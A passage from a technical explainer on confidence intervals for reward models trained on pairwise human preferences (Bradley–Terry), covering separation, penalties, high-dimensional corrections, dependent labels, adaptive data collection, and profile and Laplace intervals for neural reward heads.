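Both intervals are bounded because some pairs still break the pattern. Raising α and lowering λ to match changes the predictions for those pairs and eventually worsens the fit. At a correlation of exactly 1 no such pairs exist, so the two weights can offset each other perfectly and the problem becomes structural. Velluet and colleagues report a case close to this in a model of sugar-beet growth, where adjusting one parameter could cancel up to 93% of the effect of a small change in another. They call such a model identifiable in the strict sense, but warn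 that noisy data may not give a satisfactory interval.

The correlation between accuracy and length does little harm to predictions for new pairs in which the more accurate response is also longer. With a correlation of 0.95, if one response is more accurate and longer by one standard deviation each, the standard error of the reward difference is 28% smaller than it would be with uncorrelated features. If the response is instead more accurate but shorter by the same amounts, the standard error is 4.5 times as large as with uncorrelated features. A policy that learns to write long wrong answers produces pairs of this second kind.

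### Too many features

A reward with many features can separate the data even when no single feature predicts every choice. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) works out when this happens for logistic regression with random Gaussian features. If the choices are coin flips unrelated to the features, a finite estimate almost certainly exists when the number of features is less than half the number of comparisons, and almost certainly doesn't when it is more than half.

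The limit of one half extends a counting result by Thomas Cover. With n comparisons and m features in general position, the probability that coin-flip choices are separable equals the probability of getting at most m − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses. With 4,096 features, this probability is above 99.9% at 7,900 comparisons, one half at 8,192, and below 0.1% at 8,500.

A real preference signal makes separation easier, because the true weights already put most choices on the right side. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true reward difference across comparisons. Candès and Sur prove that the limiting ratio of features to comparisons is

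h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²].

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and (u)₊ is u when u is positive and zero otherwise. To get V, take another standard normal variable X and keep its sign with probability σ(γX), flipping it otherwise. With no signal (γ = 0), tV − Z is normal with variance 1 + t², so the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, which has a minimum of one half at t = 0. As γ grows, h(γ) falls towards zero. The formula holds for models without an intercept, such as reward models.

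A realistic value of γ is about 2.4, at which two people who share the same reward and judge independently would agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did. At this value, the formula gives a limit of about 0.31, so a linear head on 4,096 features needs about 13,000 comparisons instead of 8,192 for a finite estimate.

| Comparisons | Features per comparison | Estimate with no signal | Estimate with γ = 2.4 |
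|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | infinite | infinite |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | finite | infinite |
| 62,000 | 0.07 | finite | finite |

With 5,000 comparisons, the feature differences can span all 4,096 dimensions, so every weight is structurally identifiable. But the data are still separated, and some confidence intervals are unbounded. With 10,000 comparisons, less noisy labels can turn a finite estimate into an infinite one. With 62,000 comparisons, the estimate is finite, but the ordinary 3.84 threshold can still be wrong, as the next section explains.

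These figures assume that the features are frozen and Gaussian, the comparisons are independent, and people follow the Bradley–Terry model. They are limits for large datasets, although simulations by Candès and Sur with 4,000 observations matched the predicted curve closely. Correlation between the features doesn't affect the result, because an invertible linear change of features can't create or remove separation. The Gaussian assumption is more doubtful for a language model's internal representations, and pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. A developer with a dataset can skip these idealisations and use the linear program to test for separation directly. Training the whole network makes separation easier still, because the features can adapt to the labels.

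### Penalties that make the answer finite

Developers seldom see infinite rewards because their training methods prevent them. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, has the same effect under plain gradient descent. Early stopping ends training before the weights grow large. Firth's penalty adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood, and that term falls without limit as the weights go to infinity. When there is only one reward difference to estimate, this is equivalent to adding half a win for each side.

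All of them give a finite answer for ten wins in ten:

| Method | Setting | Reward difference | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, penalty c·δ²/2 | c = 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| | c = 0.1 | 3.36 | 97% |
| | c = 0.01 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| Early stopping, step size × steps | 10 | 2.18 | 90% |
| | 100 | 4.57 | 99.0% |
| | 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% |
| Firth | none | 3.04 | 95% |

For the early-stopping rows, the fit starts from zero and follows the gradient of the average loss in small steps. The likelihood interval of 1.55 upwards contains all of these answers, so the choices don't determine which is best. In KL-penalised training with β at 0.5, changing c from 1 to 0.01 raises the factor by which the policy favours A over B from 26 to about 36,000.

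Penalties can decide rankings as well. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an example with four items and seven comparisons. Adding 0.1 imaginary wins in each direction to every pair ranks item 2 above item 4, but adding 0.5 reverses their order. Yan instead adds imaginary wins only to pairs that people compared, which keeps item 2 ahead for every value tried from 0.001 to 2. That stability isn't strong evidence for item 2, because without any penalty, forcing a tie between the two items raises twice the loss by only 0.68, far below the 95% cutoff of 3.84.

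Penalised intervals have the same problem. After ten wins in ten, Firth's method gives a Wald interval from 0.07 to 6.02. No other result of ten comparisons gives a higher upper end, so the interval always misses a true difference of 7. Kosmidis and Firth prove this in general. The penalised estimate can take only finitely many values, so some true values are too extreme for any of the intervals to contain. Intervals from profiling the penalised likelihood also have this problem.

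Bayesian priors with hard limits can be even more misleading. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, studied a cell-biology model in which one practically non-identifiable parameter had a best-fit value near −1.8 on a log10 scale. With a uniform prior from −5 to 5 on that scale, most of the posterior samples landed above 0, on a long plateau where the fit was worse but the range of values was much wider. After more measurements, the estimate settled close to −1.8. The same effect appears with ten wins in ten comparisons. A uniform prior on δ from −10 to 10 gives a posterior median of 6.4, and widening the prior to ±100 raises the median to 51.4.

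Penalties are still useful in training. In *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, Varin and Firth (2024) simulated tournaments and found that a ridge penalty predicted unseen results best, with Firth's penalty generally second. With 20 items and little data, plain maximum likelihood predicted worse than a forecast that ignored the items' strengths. A ridge penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, and they set its weight by estimating from the data how much the items' strengths vary. The estimate for an item with few comparisons therefore draws on data about the other items, which is reasonable if the items are alike but less so for a response unlike anything in the training set.

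A developer can estimate the rewards with the penalty and still compute the profile interval from the unpenalised likelihood. A quicker check is to refit with a penalty a tenth as strong. Reward differences that barely change are well supported by the choices, but the penalty determines the size of any that grow substantially.

### Choosing the next comparisons

An open-ended interval becomes bounded when the data are no longer separated. For each direction v that contradicts none of the existing choices, at least one new choice must contradict it. Getting such a choice by repeating the same pair can take many comparisons. If A's true lead over B is 5, it takes 447 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing B chosen over A at least once.

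Comparing A and B through an intermediate response M takes far fewer comparisons. If M lies halfway, 2.5 below A and 2.5 above B, then 47 comparisons of A with M and 47 of M with B give a 95% chance that both sets contain at least one upset, which is enough to make the estimate of A − B finite. In the running example, M could be an answer with half its claims correct. For a long chain with equal numbers of comparisons at each link, steps of about 2.4 give the most precise estimate of the total difference. This step size also maximises the information from a single feature. The method assumes that reward differences add up as they do in the Bradley–Terry model.

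To choose among many candidate pairs, Raue and colleagues recommend following the profile and measuring wherever the model's predictions vary most along it. Take the reward difference between the accurate draft and the wrong draft 500 words longer, whose interval is −2.60 to 1.63. The best-fitting weights are α = 1.83 and λ = 0.89 at the lower end, and α = 2.18 and λ = 0.11 at the upper end. They predict these win rates for the first response in each candidate pair:

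| Candidate pair | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate vs wrong, equal length | 86% | 90% |
| 100 words longer vs shorter, equally accurate | 71% | 53% |
| 500 words longer vs shorter, equally accurate | 99% | 63% |
| Accurate vs wrong and 500 words longer | 7% | 84% |

Twenty comparisons of the last kind would cut the standard error of the reward difference from 1.07 to about 0.42, while twenty more equal-length comparisons of accurate and wrong answers would leave it at 1.07. The direct comparisons also avoid extrapolating the effect of length beyond 100 words. For an interval with no upper end, one can make the same table by using a very large value as the upper end.

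The same reasoning applies to correlated features. When differences in accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.95, a pair in which one response is one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation shorter carries about 40 times as much information about the trade-off as a typical pair. Enlarging the dataset by 5% with such pairs would triple the information about the trade-off.

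The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes recent work that automates the choice of pairs by maximising the determinant of the Fisher information, which roughly minimises the volume of the joint confidence region. Shen and colleagues applied classical designs to the last linear layer of a reward model and found that two of them performed best and most stably across models and datasets. The determinant depends on precision in every direction, so a developer concerned with one reward difference would do better to minimise the variance of that difference. Both calculations need a finite estimate, because p(1 − p) falls to zero when a predicted choice is certain. With separated data, only the penalty keeps the estimate finite, so the penalty affects which pairs look informative.

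Selecting pairs can also introduce errors when a language model supplies the labels instead of people. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's deviations from human preferences may cancel out over ordinary comparisons but not over the selected ones. If the judge favours long answers, for instance, that bias would have its full effect on a batch that pairs short accurate answers with long wrong ones, and the confidence interval would narrow around the judge's preferences instead of people's.

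## When the stated confidence level is wrong

A finite, narrow interval can still miss the truth far more than 5% of the time. The 3.84 cut-off gives 95% intervals only if four conditions hold:

- The dataset contains many comparisons for every weight in the model.
- The choice model is right, so people choose according to the logistic function of a reward difference that the model can represent.
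- The labels are independent of one another.
- Nobody used earlier labels to decide which pairs to compare next, or when to stop.

### Many features

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated datasets with 4,000 coin-flip labels and 1,200 random Gaussian features unrelated to the labels. Every true weight was therefore zero, and a 95% interval should have excluded zero 5% of the time. Over 480,000 tests, the rate was 11.1%. At the 99.9% level, it was 0.75% instead of 0.1%. The Bartlett correction, a standard small-sample adjustment that rescales the test statistic by its approximate average, only reduced the 11.1% to 7.0%.

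When the ratio of features to comparisons stays fixed below one half as both grow, twice the loss in log-likelihood provably follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by a factor above 1. This factor is the actual variance of an estimated weight divided by the variance implied by the curvature at the estimate. At 0.3 features per comparison, the factor is about 1.5, so the correct cut-off for a 5% test is about 5.8. With that cut-off, the tests rejected 5.01% of the time.

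The theorem assumes that the features don't predict the labels at all, in which case a reward model would be useless. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) extends it to features that do predict them. The factor then also depends on γ, the standard deviation of the true reward difference across comparisons, and the estimated weights are too large on average. The table combines the results of both papers for a weight whose true value is zero.

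| Features per comparison | γ | 95% intervals that miss | Correct cut-off | Other weights inflated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 7% | 4.5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 10.8% | 5.7 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 11.1% | 5.8 | no signal to inflate |

A linear head with 4,096 features and 41,000 comparisons has a feature-to-comparison ratio of 0.1. The distortion is even milder with 62,000 comparisons, and it is negligible in the running example, which has two weights and 200 comparisons.

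The inflation also affects reward differences. With 0.2 features per comparison, the estimated reward difference for a new pair from the training distribution is 1.5 times the true one, plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.1, almost as large as the spread of the true differences. A true difference of 2 (an 88% win rate) is estimated on average as 3 (a 95% win rate). In KL-penalised training with β at 0.5, this overestimate raises the factor by which the policy favours the better response from 55 to about 400.

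*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) covers correlated features and gives a corrected interval, which uses the larger standard error and then divides both endpoints by the inflation factor. If the estimated difference for the new pair is 4, the ordinary Wald interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 and the corrected one from about −0.1 to 5.4, so only the ordinary interval rules out a tie.

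The correction requires γ, which nobody observes. Sur and Candès estimate it by drawing smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until the choices become separated. They infer γ from the size at which this happens, because a stronger signal makes separation occur at a larger subset size. The theory assumes Gaussian features, although simulations with features that took only three values agreed with it. It also assumes frozen features and no penalty on the weights.

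Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, drop the assumptions about features and signal altogether. For any fixed set of n comparisons with m features, they prove that a joint region for all the weights contains the truth at least 95% of the time if it includes every w for which

ℓ_max − ℓ(w) ≤ m log(en/m) + log 20.

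The guarantee holds even for separated data, but it requires a much larger cut-off for twice the loss. The cut-off rises from 5.99 to 28.4 in the running example, and from 4,246 to about 30,500 with 4,096 features and 62,000 comparisons. Provably, no cut-off of a smaller order works for every design with three or more features.

Joint regions also need more data than single intervals before the chi-square cut-off becomes accurate. Chardon and colleagues show that, for Gaussian features without signal, m^(3/2)/n must be small for the joint cut-off to be accurate, where m is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, m^(3/2) is about 262,000, so 262,000 comparisons would be too few to trust the joint cut-off of 4,246. For a single weight, a small m/n is enough.

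### A wrong choice model

If the choice model is wrong, there may be no true weight for the interval to contain. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the estimate then converges to the weights that best match the real choice probabilities on average over the pairs in the data.

In the earlier example, 66% of people love long answers and 34% hate them, so the longer answer wins 62% of the time when it is 100 words longer and 66% when it is 300 words longer. If a developer fits a single λ to equal numbers of 100-word and 300-word pairs, the estimate converges to 0.25. This implies that an answer 500 words longer wins 78% of the time, but the true figure is 66%. More data narrows the confidence interval around 78%. If nine in ten pairs differ by only 100 words, the estimate converges to 0.37 instead, even though people's preferences are the same.

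The standard error also needs a new formula, because the usual one assumes that the model is right. Let w* be the value to which the estimate ŵ converges. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the feature difference, yᵢ the label and pᵢ the win probability that w* predicts. The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero at ŵ, and expanding it around w* gives

ŵ − w* ≈ H⁻¹ Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)dᵢ, where H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ.

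If J is the variance of the sum Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)dᵢ, the variance of ŵ is approximately

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹.

Statisticians call H⁻¹JH⁻¹ the sandwich variance. With independent labels, one can estimate J by Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²dᵢdᵢᵀ, evaluating pᵢ at ŵ. When the model is right, (yᵢ − pᵢ)² averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so J equals H on average and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹. The corresponding fix for a profile interval of a reward difference c·w is to multiply the cutoff 3.84 by the ratio of the sandwich variance of c·w to its usual variance.

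For independent binary choices, the sandwich correction is often tiny. With 100 pairs of each length difference in the example above, it raises the standard error of λ from 0.067 to 0.068. The formula corrects the width of an interval around 0.25, but not the prediction for 500 words. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states that error bounds for a misspecified reward must include an approximation error that may not vanish with more preference data.

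One can choose an estimation target that doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this for scores of whole language models. It converts the win rate for each pair of models into log odds, then fits score differences to those log odds by least squares, weighting every pair equally. The resulting scores have a clear meaning even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but they generally differ from the maximum-likelihood scores.

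### Labels that share an annotator or a prompt

Dependence between labels can distort the standard error much more. In the invented dataset, people chose the longer answer in 62 of 100 pairs, which gave λ = 0.49 with a standard error of 0.21. Suppose ten annotators labelled ten pairs each. Six of them chose the longer answer nine times each, and the other four chose it twice each.

To allow for this, we add up the residuals yᵢ − pᵢ for each annotator before squaring. The six annotators each have a total of 9 − 6.2 = 2.8 and the four each have a total of 2 − 6.2 = −4.2, so J is 6 × 2.8² + 4 × 4.2² = 117.6. H is still 23.6. The standard error becomes √117.6/23.6 = 0.46, and the Wald interval widens from 0.09–0.89 to −0.41–1.39. The 100 labels carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the profile cut-off rises from 3.84 to about 19. Ten annotators are too few to estimate J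 well. A common adjustment replaces 1.96 with 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to −0.55–1.53.

The wider interval is right if the developer wants to know what people in general prefer. If only these ten annotators matter, the original interval is wide enough, because each of them is fairly consistent.

Labels that share a prompt can also depend on one another, and the same calculation works with prompts as the groups. When both kinds of dependence matter, one can add the annotator and prompt versions of J and subtract the version that groups labels sharing both an annotator and a prompt.

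Comparisons taken from the same ranking are particularly dependent on each other. If K responses are equally good and people rank them at random, treating the K(K − 1)/2 pairs as independent understates the variance of a reward difference by a factor of (K + 1)/3. The 36 pairs from one of InstructGPT's nine-response rankings would then estimate a reward difference only about as precisely as 11 independent comparisons.

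Another approach is to model the dependence. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models in which each judge's scores for the items vary around the average scores, so comparisons by the same judge are correlated when they share an item. One dataset in the review contains about 4,450 answers from only 303 students. The full likelihood of such a model is hard to compute, so Cattelan explores a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies together the joint probabilities of pairs of answers.

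### Comparisons chosen along the way

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often collect comparisons adaptively, using past labels to choose new pairs. This doesn't change the likelihood, because the probability of each choice for a given pair is still a logistic function of the reward difference, and the rule for picking pairs depends on the unknown weights only through past labels. The maximum-likelihood estimate and the profile curve therefore stay the same, but the 3.84 cut-off may no longer give 95% coverage.

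Suppose a developer collects comparisons between two equally good responses in batches of 100. After each batch, the developer uses all the comparisons so far to recompute a 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward, and stops if the interval excludes zero or after ten batches. Each interval has about a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero, but the chance that the developer ends up reporting a difference that doesn't exist is about 19%.

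Using early results to choose which pairs to keep comparing can also bias the estimates. Suppose two responses are exactly as good as a reference response, and each is compared with the reference ten times. The developer keeps testing the one with more wins and drops the other. On average, the dropped response has won only 41% of its comparisons, and it never gets the further comparisons that would correct this.

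The simplest remedy is to collect a final batch of pairs without looking at the earlier labels and compute the interval from that batch alone. Another is to use a cut-off that accounts for continuous checking. In the approach Chardon and colleagues describe, a forecaster states a probability for each label before seeing it. Each candidate reward difference also gives a probability for the labels so far, and one divides the forecaster's probability for those labels by the candidate's. If the candidate is the true difference, this ratio reaches 20 at any point in at most 5% of studies, so one can exclude any candidate whose ratio reaches 20.

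For a single pair of responses, a simple forecast of the probability of a win in the next comparison is (wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2). After 62 wins in 100 comparisons, this method has assigned the observed sequence only 2.2 times the probability that a fair coin would, so the interval still includes a reward difference of zero. The ordinary profile interval excludes zero, because twice the increase in loss there is 5.8. For rewards with many features, the forecasting guarantee can be very weak, because the usual bounds on the forecaster's performance grow with the size of the true weights. Chardon and colleagues prove a tighter bound, but it requires a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't apply here.

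### Other ways to build an interval

When every item has its own score, the number of parameters grows with the number of items. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, study what happens when people compare only a small share of the possible pairs. Their 95% interval for a score difference is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(1/vᵢ + 1/vⱼ),

where vᵢ adds up p(1 − p) over all the comparisons that involve item i. The formula ignores uncertainty about the opponents, which is reasonable if each item has many of them. In the earlier chain of four answers, where only eight comparisons linked B to C, it would give A − C a standard error of 0.31 instead of the correct 0.84.

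In simulations with 500 equally good items and about 23 comparisons per item, the intervals contained the true difference 93% of the time. With 100 items and 10 comparisons per item, 70% of datasets had no finite estimate. The intervals that could be computed still contained the true difference about 93% of the time.

Their proof of normality requires the share of compared pairs to be well above (log n)^(1/5)/n^(1/10), where n is the number of items. This threshold is 0.70 for 2,000 items, yet in simulations the intervals had 94% to 95% coverage when the share was 0.06. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) traces the strict condition to an approximation of the inverse information matrix and avoids it with a different proof. These results suit leaderboards, where each language model takes part in many comparisons, better than reward model training data, where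 most responses appear in only a few.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the model many times, perhaps 1,000, instead of using a formula. Each refit uses a new dataset of the same size as the original, drawn at random with replacement from the original comparisons. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Like the sandwich variance, this method allows for a wrong choice model. Resampling whole annotators instead of single labels also allows for dependence among labels from the same annotator. In the example with ten annotators, this would again give a standard error of about 0.46, whereas resampling single labels would give about 0.21.

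The bootstrap works poorly near separation. If A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, 11% of resamples contain only wins for A, so the bootstrap interval's upper endpoint is infinite, whereas the profile interval ends at 3.28. Large models have the same problem. At a realistic signal strength, a linear head on 4,096 features needs about 13,000 comparisons for a finite estimate, so 18,000 are usually enough. But a resample of those 18,000 contains only about 11,400 distinct comparisons, and repeats don't help prevent separation, so most refits would give infinite weights.

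A third construction does not assume a logistic curve. In *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) model people who choose repeatedly between two options, such as comedies and romances. The probability of choosing the first option is h(r), where r is its share of the person's past choices. They assume only that h never decreases. The best-fitting h is a step function, and profiling its value at one point gives a confidence interval for h at that point.

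Wilks' theorem doesn't apply, because h can't be described by a fixed, finite number of parameters. Fixing h at one point changes the fitted curve only nearby, in a window that shrinks as data accumulate. Twice the resulting loss in log-likelihood converges to a distribution built from Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) plus a parabola, rather than to a chi-square distribution. This distribution is the same whatever the true curve, so one table of cut-offs covers every case. A Wald interval would require estimating the slope of h and the density of the data near the point.

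Across 30 simulated settings with 100 datasets each, these intervals had 91% to 99% coverage. Because they assume so little, halving their width takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The theorem doesn't cover a reward fitted to the same choices. But a similar method could plausibly check a finished reward model by estimating how win rates in fresh comparisons rise with the difference in the model's scores.

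### Estimating annotators' consistency along with the reward

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, address one specific way in which the ordinary model is wrong, which is that some annotators are more consistent than others. In their model, an annotator with profile x (age, education, experience with chatbots and so on) prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

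σ(k(x) × w·d), where k(x) = ψ₀(x) + g·ψ(x).

Here d is the feature difference, ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the profile, and the method estimates the reward weights w and the consistency weights g together. Someone with a negative k tends to choose the worse response.

Liu, Lu and Sun fix the coefficient of ψ₀ at 1 and require that ψ₀ isn't zero everywhere, to stop the scales of w and k from trading off. They also assume that the information about w remains positive in every direction after allowing for g. Without this assumption, changes in g could still rescale k if ψ₀ were a weighted sum of the other profile features.

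The log-likelihood is concave in w for fixed g and in g for fixed w, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates, taking one gradient step for w and then one for g. The proof that it converges requires a starting point close enough to the truth and only weak interaction between the two sets of weights. With enough steps, the result has the same limiting distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate. It is normal, and the information about w is

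I_ww − I_wg I_gg⁻¹ I_gw,

where each I is a block of the Fisher information matrix. The subtracted term is the cost of not knowing g, just as refitting B earlier reduced the information about A. This matrix gives a Wald interval for each reward.

In simulations with three reward weights and two consistency weights, intervals for four rewards contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600. The theory assumes the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, so it doesn't include the corrections described above for models with many features.

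The paper then fits the model to 42,306 pairs from the PRISM dataset, with 2,048 features from a frozen language model and 38 profile features. Annotators aged 55 to 64 and those somewhat familiar with language models were estimated to be more consistent than the baseline groups, and those unsure whether they had used one were estimated to be less consistent. But the confidence intervals are implausibly narrow. The coefficient for men is 0.053, with an interval of 0.050 to 0.057. The information one comparison gives about such a coefficient is at most a quarter of the squared reward difference, so this precision would require typical reward differences of around 5. The two example pairs in the paper have differences of 0.02 and 1.5. The analysis also treats the pairs as independent, although each of the 1,500 annotators supplied about 28 of them.

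The intervals for reward differences, by contrast, are too wide. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards because the two answers came from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated, and the method gives much too wide an interval when the answers are similar. For one pair with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference was −1.138 to 1.183. Liu, Lu and Sun also used such intervals to compare two language models on 805 prompts, counting an interval that contained zero as a tie. The better-scoring model had only six more wins than losses.

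Another experiment used the lower end of each reward's interval for best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the answers in place of human judges. For plain best-of-N, choosing by the lower bound instead of the estimate raised the average Eurus score by 0.7% to 2.2%, depending on N. Across four variants of best-of-N and five values of N, the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 cases. The paper gives no standard errors, and the 20 cases share the same prompts and answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 independent trials.

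Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward depends on an arbitrary zero point, because the standard error of a single reward changes with that zero point. Adding the same vector to the features of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the fitted weights or the ranking by estimated reward, but it can change which answer has the highest lower bound. Bounds on the difference between each answer's reward and that of a fixed reference answer don't have this problem.

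## Confidence bounds for neural reward models

A bound on the reward difference between two answers means the same thing for a neural network as for a two-weight model, but it is much harder to compute because each refit requires training the network again. Networks also usually have far more weights than there are comparisons, so the comparisons alone may not bound the difference at all.

### Profiling a network

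The prediction profile that Kreutz and colleagues defined applies directly to neural reward models, with the same 3.84 cut-off. To compute it, the analyst fixes the reward difference between responses A and B at a chosen value z, retrains the whole network under that constraint, and records how much the fit worsens.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*, did this for small classifiers, using a shortcut that avoids retraining for every z. Applied to a reward model, it would work like this:

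1. Train the network on the comparisons.
2. Copy it, and train the copy to reproduce the original's predictions for all the comparisons while also fitting one imaginary comparison that A wins.
3. Blend the two networks' reward differences in whatever proportion makes A − B equal z, and compute the log-likelihood of the real choices under the blend.
4. Raise z until twice the loss reaches 3.84. For the lower end, do the same with an imaginary comparison that B wins.

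In a test with 80 data points in two classes, the intervals for the class probability widened to the full range from 0 to 1 far from the data. An ensemble of ten networks and a dropout method (both explained below) still gave very confident predictions there. A network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones gave an interval of 0.05 to 1.00 for an image of a one turned on its side.

Such wide intervals are expected from a flexible network. In the running example, the reward difference between an accurate draft and a wrong draft 500 words longer had an interval of −2.60 to 1.63, assuming that reward is linear in length. Now suppose no training response was longer than 400 words, the two drafts have 100 and 600 words, and the network has a hidden unit that computes max(0, length − 4), with length in hundreds of words. The unit outputs zero for every training response and 2 for the long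 draft. Its outgoing weight a can therefore take any value without changing any training prediction, while the reward difference becomes α − 5λ − 2a. The profile is flat, so the interval is unbounded on both sides.

To a first approximation, 62,000 comparisons constrain at most 62,000 directions in the weight space of a network with 7 billion weights. Moving the weights along one of the other directions can usually change the reward difference for an untested pair of responses without changing the fit to the data. Testing the pair once barely helps if the network can fit every label separately. After one win for A, the interval for A's reward minus B's still runs from −1.76 upwards, so B could be the better response and win up to 85% of the time.

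Regularisation makes the interval finite. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty of c·a²/2 from the log-likelihood and computes the profile from the penalised fit. Using the parabolic approximation, the interval for the two drafts becomes:

| Penalty c | Interval for accurate minus wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| 1 | −4.9 to 4.0 |
| 0.01 | −39.7 to 38.8 |

Every row uses the same 200 choices. With a strong penalty, the network behaves like the linear model, and with a weak one the interval is too wide to be useful. Sluijterman and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation narrowed their intervals, and they warn that the intervals will be wrong if the regularisation rules out the true function.

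Pretraining has a similar effect. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and is usually brief, so the network stays fairly close to the pretrained one. If the pretrained model represents two responses similarly, fine-tuning can't easily raise the reward of one without raising the other's. The rewards of untested responses therefore depend on those of tested ones, but pretraining, not the human choices, determines how strongly.

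No one appears to have published a full profile likelihood for a large reward model. The shortcut proposed by Sluijterman and colleagues needs two extra training runs per interval, so comparing 63 drafts with a 64th would take 126 runs for one prompt. Training noise is another obstacle. Across 62,000 comparisons, the 95% likelihood-ratio cut-off of 3.84 corresponds to a change of only 0.00003 in the average loss, and two runs with different random seeds can easily differ by more than that. Sluijterman and colleagues report that repeating their procedure gives slightly different intervals, and that the problem is worse with larger datasets.

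### An exact profile for the last layer

If the developer freezes everything except the final linear layer, or "head", the profile is easy to compute. A method from *Prediction Intervals and Confidence Regions for Symbolic Regression Models* (2022) removes the need for a constrained fit by rewriting the model so that the prediction is itself a parameter. Let c be the feature difference between A and B, and pick any feature j for which cⱼ isn't zero. Setting w·c = z gives

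wⱼ = (z − Σ cₖwₖ)/cⱼ, summing over every k except j.

Fixing the reward difference z between two responses lets us eliminate one weight, which leaves an ordinary logistic regression with a known offset for each comparison. For the two drafts, z = α − 5λ, so we replace α with z + 5λ and fit only λ. Holding z at zero moves λ from 0.49 to 0.41 and α from 1.99 to 2.03, and twice the loss in log-likelihood is only 0.18. The same method works for a head with 4,096 features, leaving 4,095 weights to fit. Once the features are stored, we don't need to run the language model again.

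This method follows the exact boundary of the likelihood region, but only with the features held fixed. The interval is therefore too narrow for the whole network, just as the earlier interval for A − C was too narrow when B's score was held at its estimate. For instance, if the frozen features don't distinguish a true claim from a plausible false one, no interval for the head's weights will reveal the problem.

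### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the likelihood region with an ellipsoid. It treats the weights as normally distributed around the fitted weights ŵ, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature matrix of the log-likelihood at ŵ with its sign reversed. (If training used a penalty, H includes the penalty's curvature.)

It gives the same interval as the profile when the log-likelihood is quadratic and the reward difference is linear in the weights. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, derive this by constraining one prediction. Let ẑ be the fitted reward difference and c its gradient with respect to the weights. Near the peak, twice the loss is

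(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ).

We want the smallest loss for which c·(w − ŵ) = z − ẑ. At the minimum, H(w − ŵ) must be a multiple of c, so w − ŵ = μH⁻¹c for some number μ. The constraint then requires μ = (z − ẑ)/(cᵀH⁻¹c). Substituting this back, twice the loss is

(z − ẑ)²/(cᵀH⁻¹c).

For a reward difference z with estimate ẑ, the quadratic (z − ẑ)²/(cᵀH⁻¹c) reaches 3.84 at z = ẑ ± 1.96√(cᵀH⁻¹c). Under the Laplace approximation, z is normally distributed with mean ẑ and variance cᵀH⁻¹c, so the central 95% range of this distribution has the same endpoints.

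Outside this quadratic case, the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example of ten wins in ten, a ridge penalty of 0.01·δ²/2 gave an estimate of 5.25. The Laplace interval runs from −2.6 to 13.1 and includes a tie. The profile interval from the same penalised log-likelihood runs from 1.45 to 20.5. Like the Wald interval, the Laplace interval does not reflect how lopsided the curve is.

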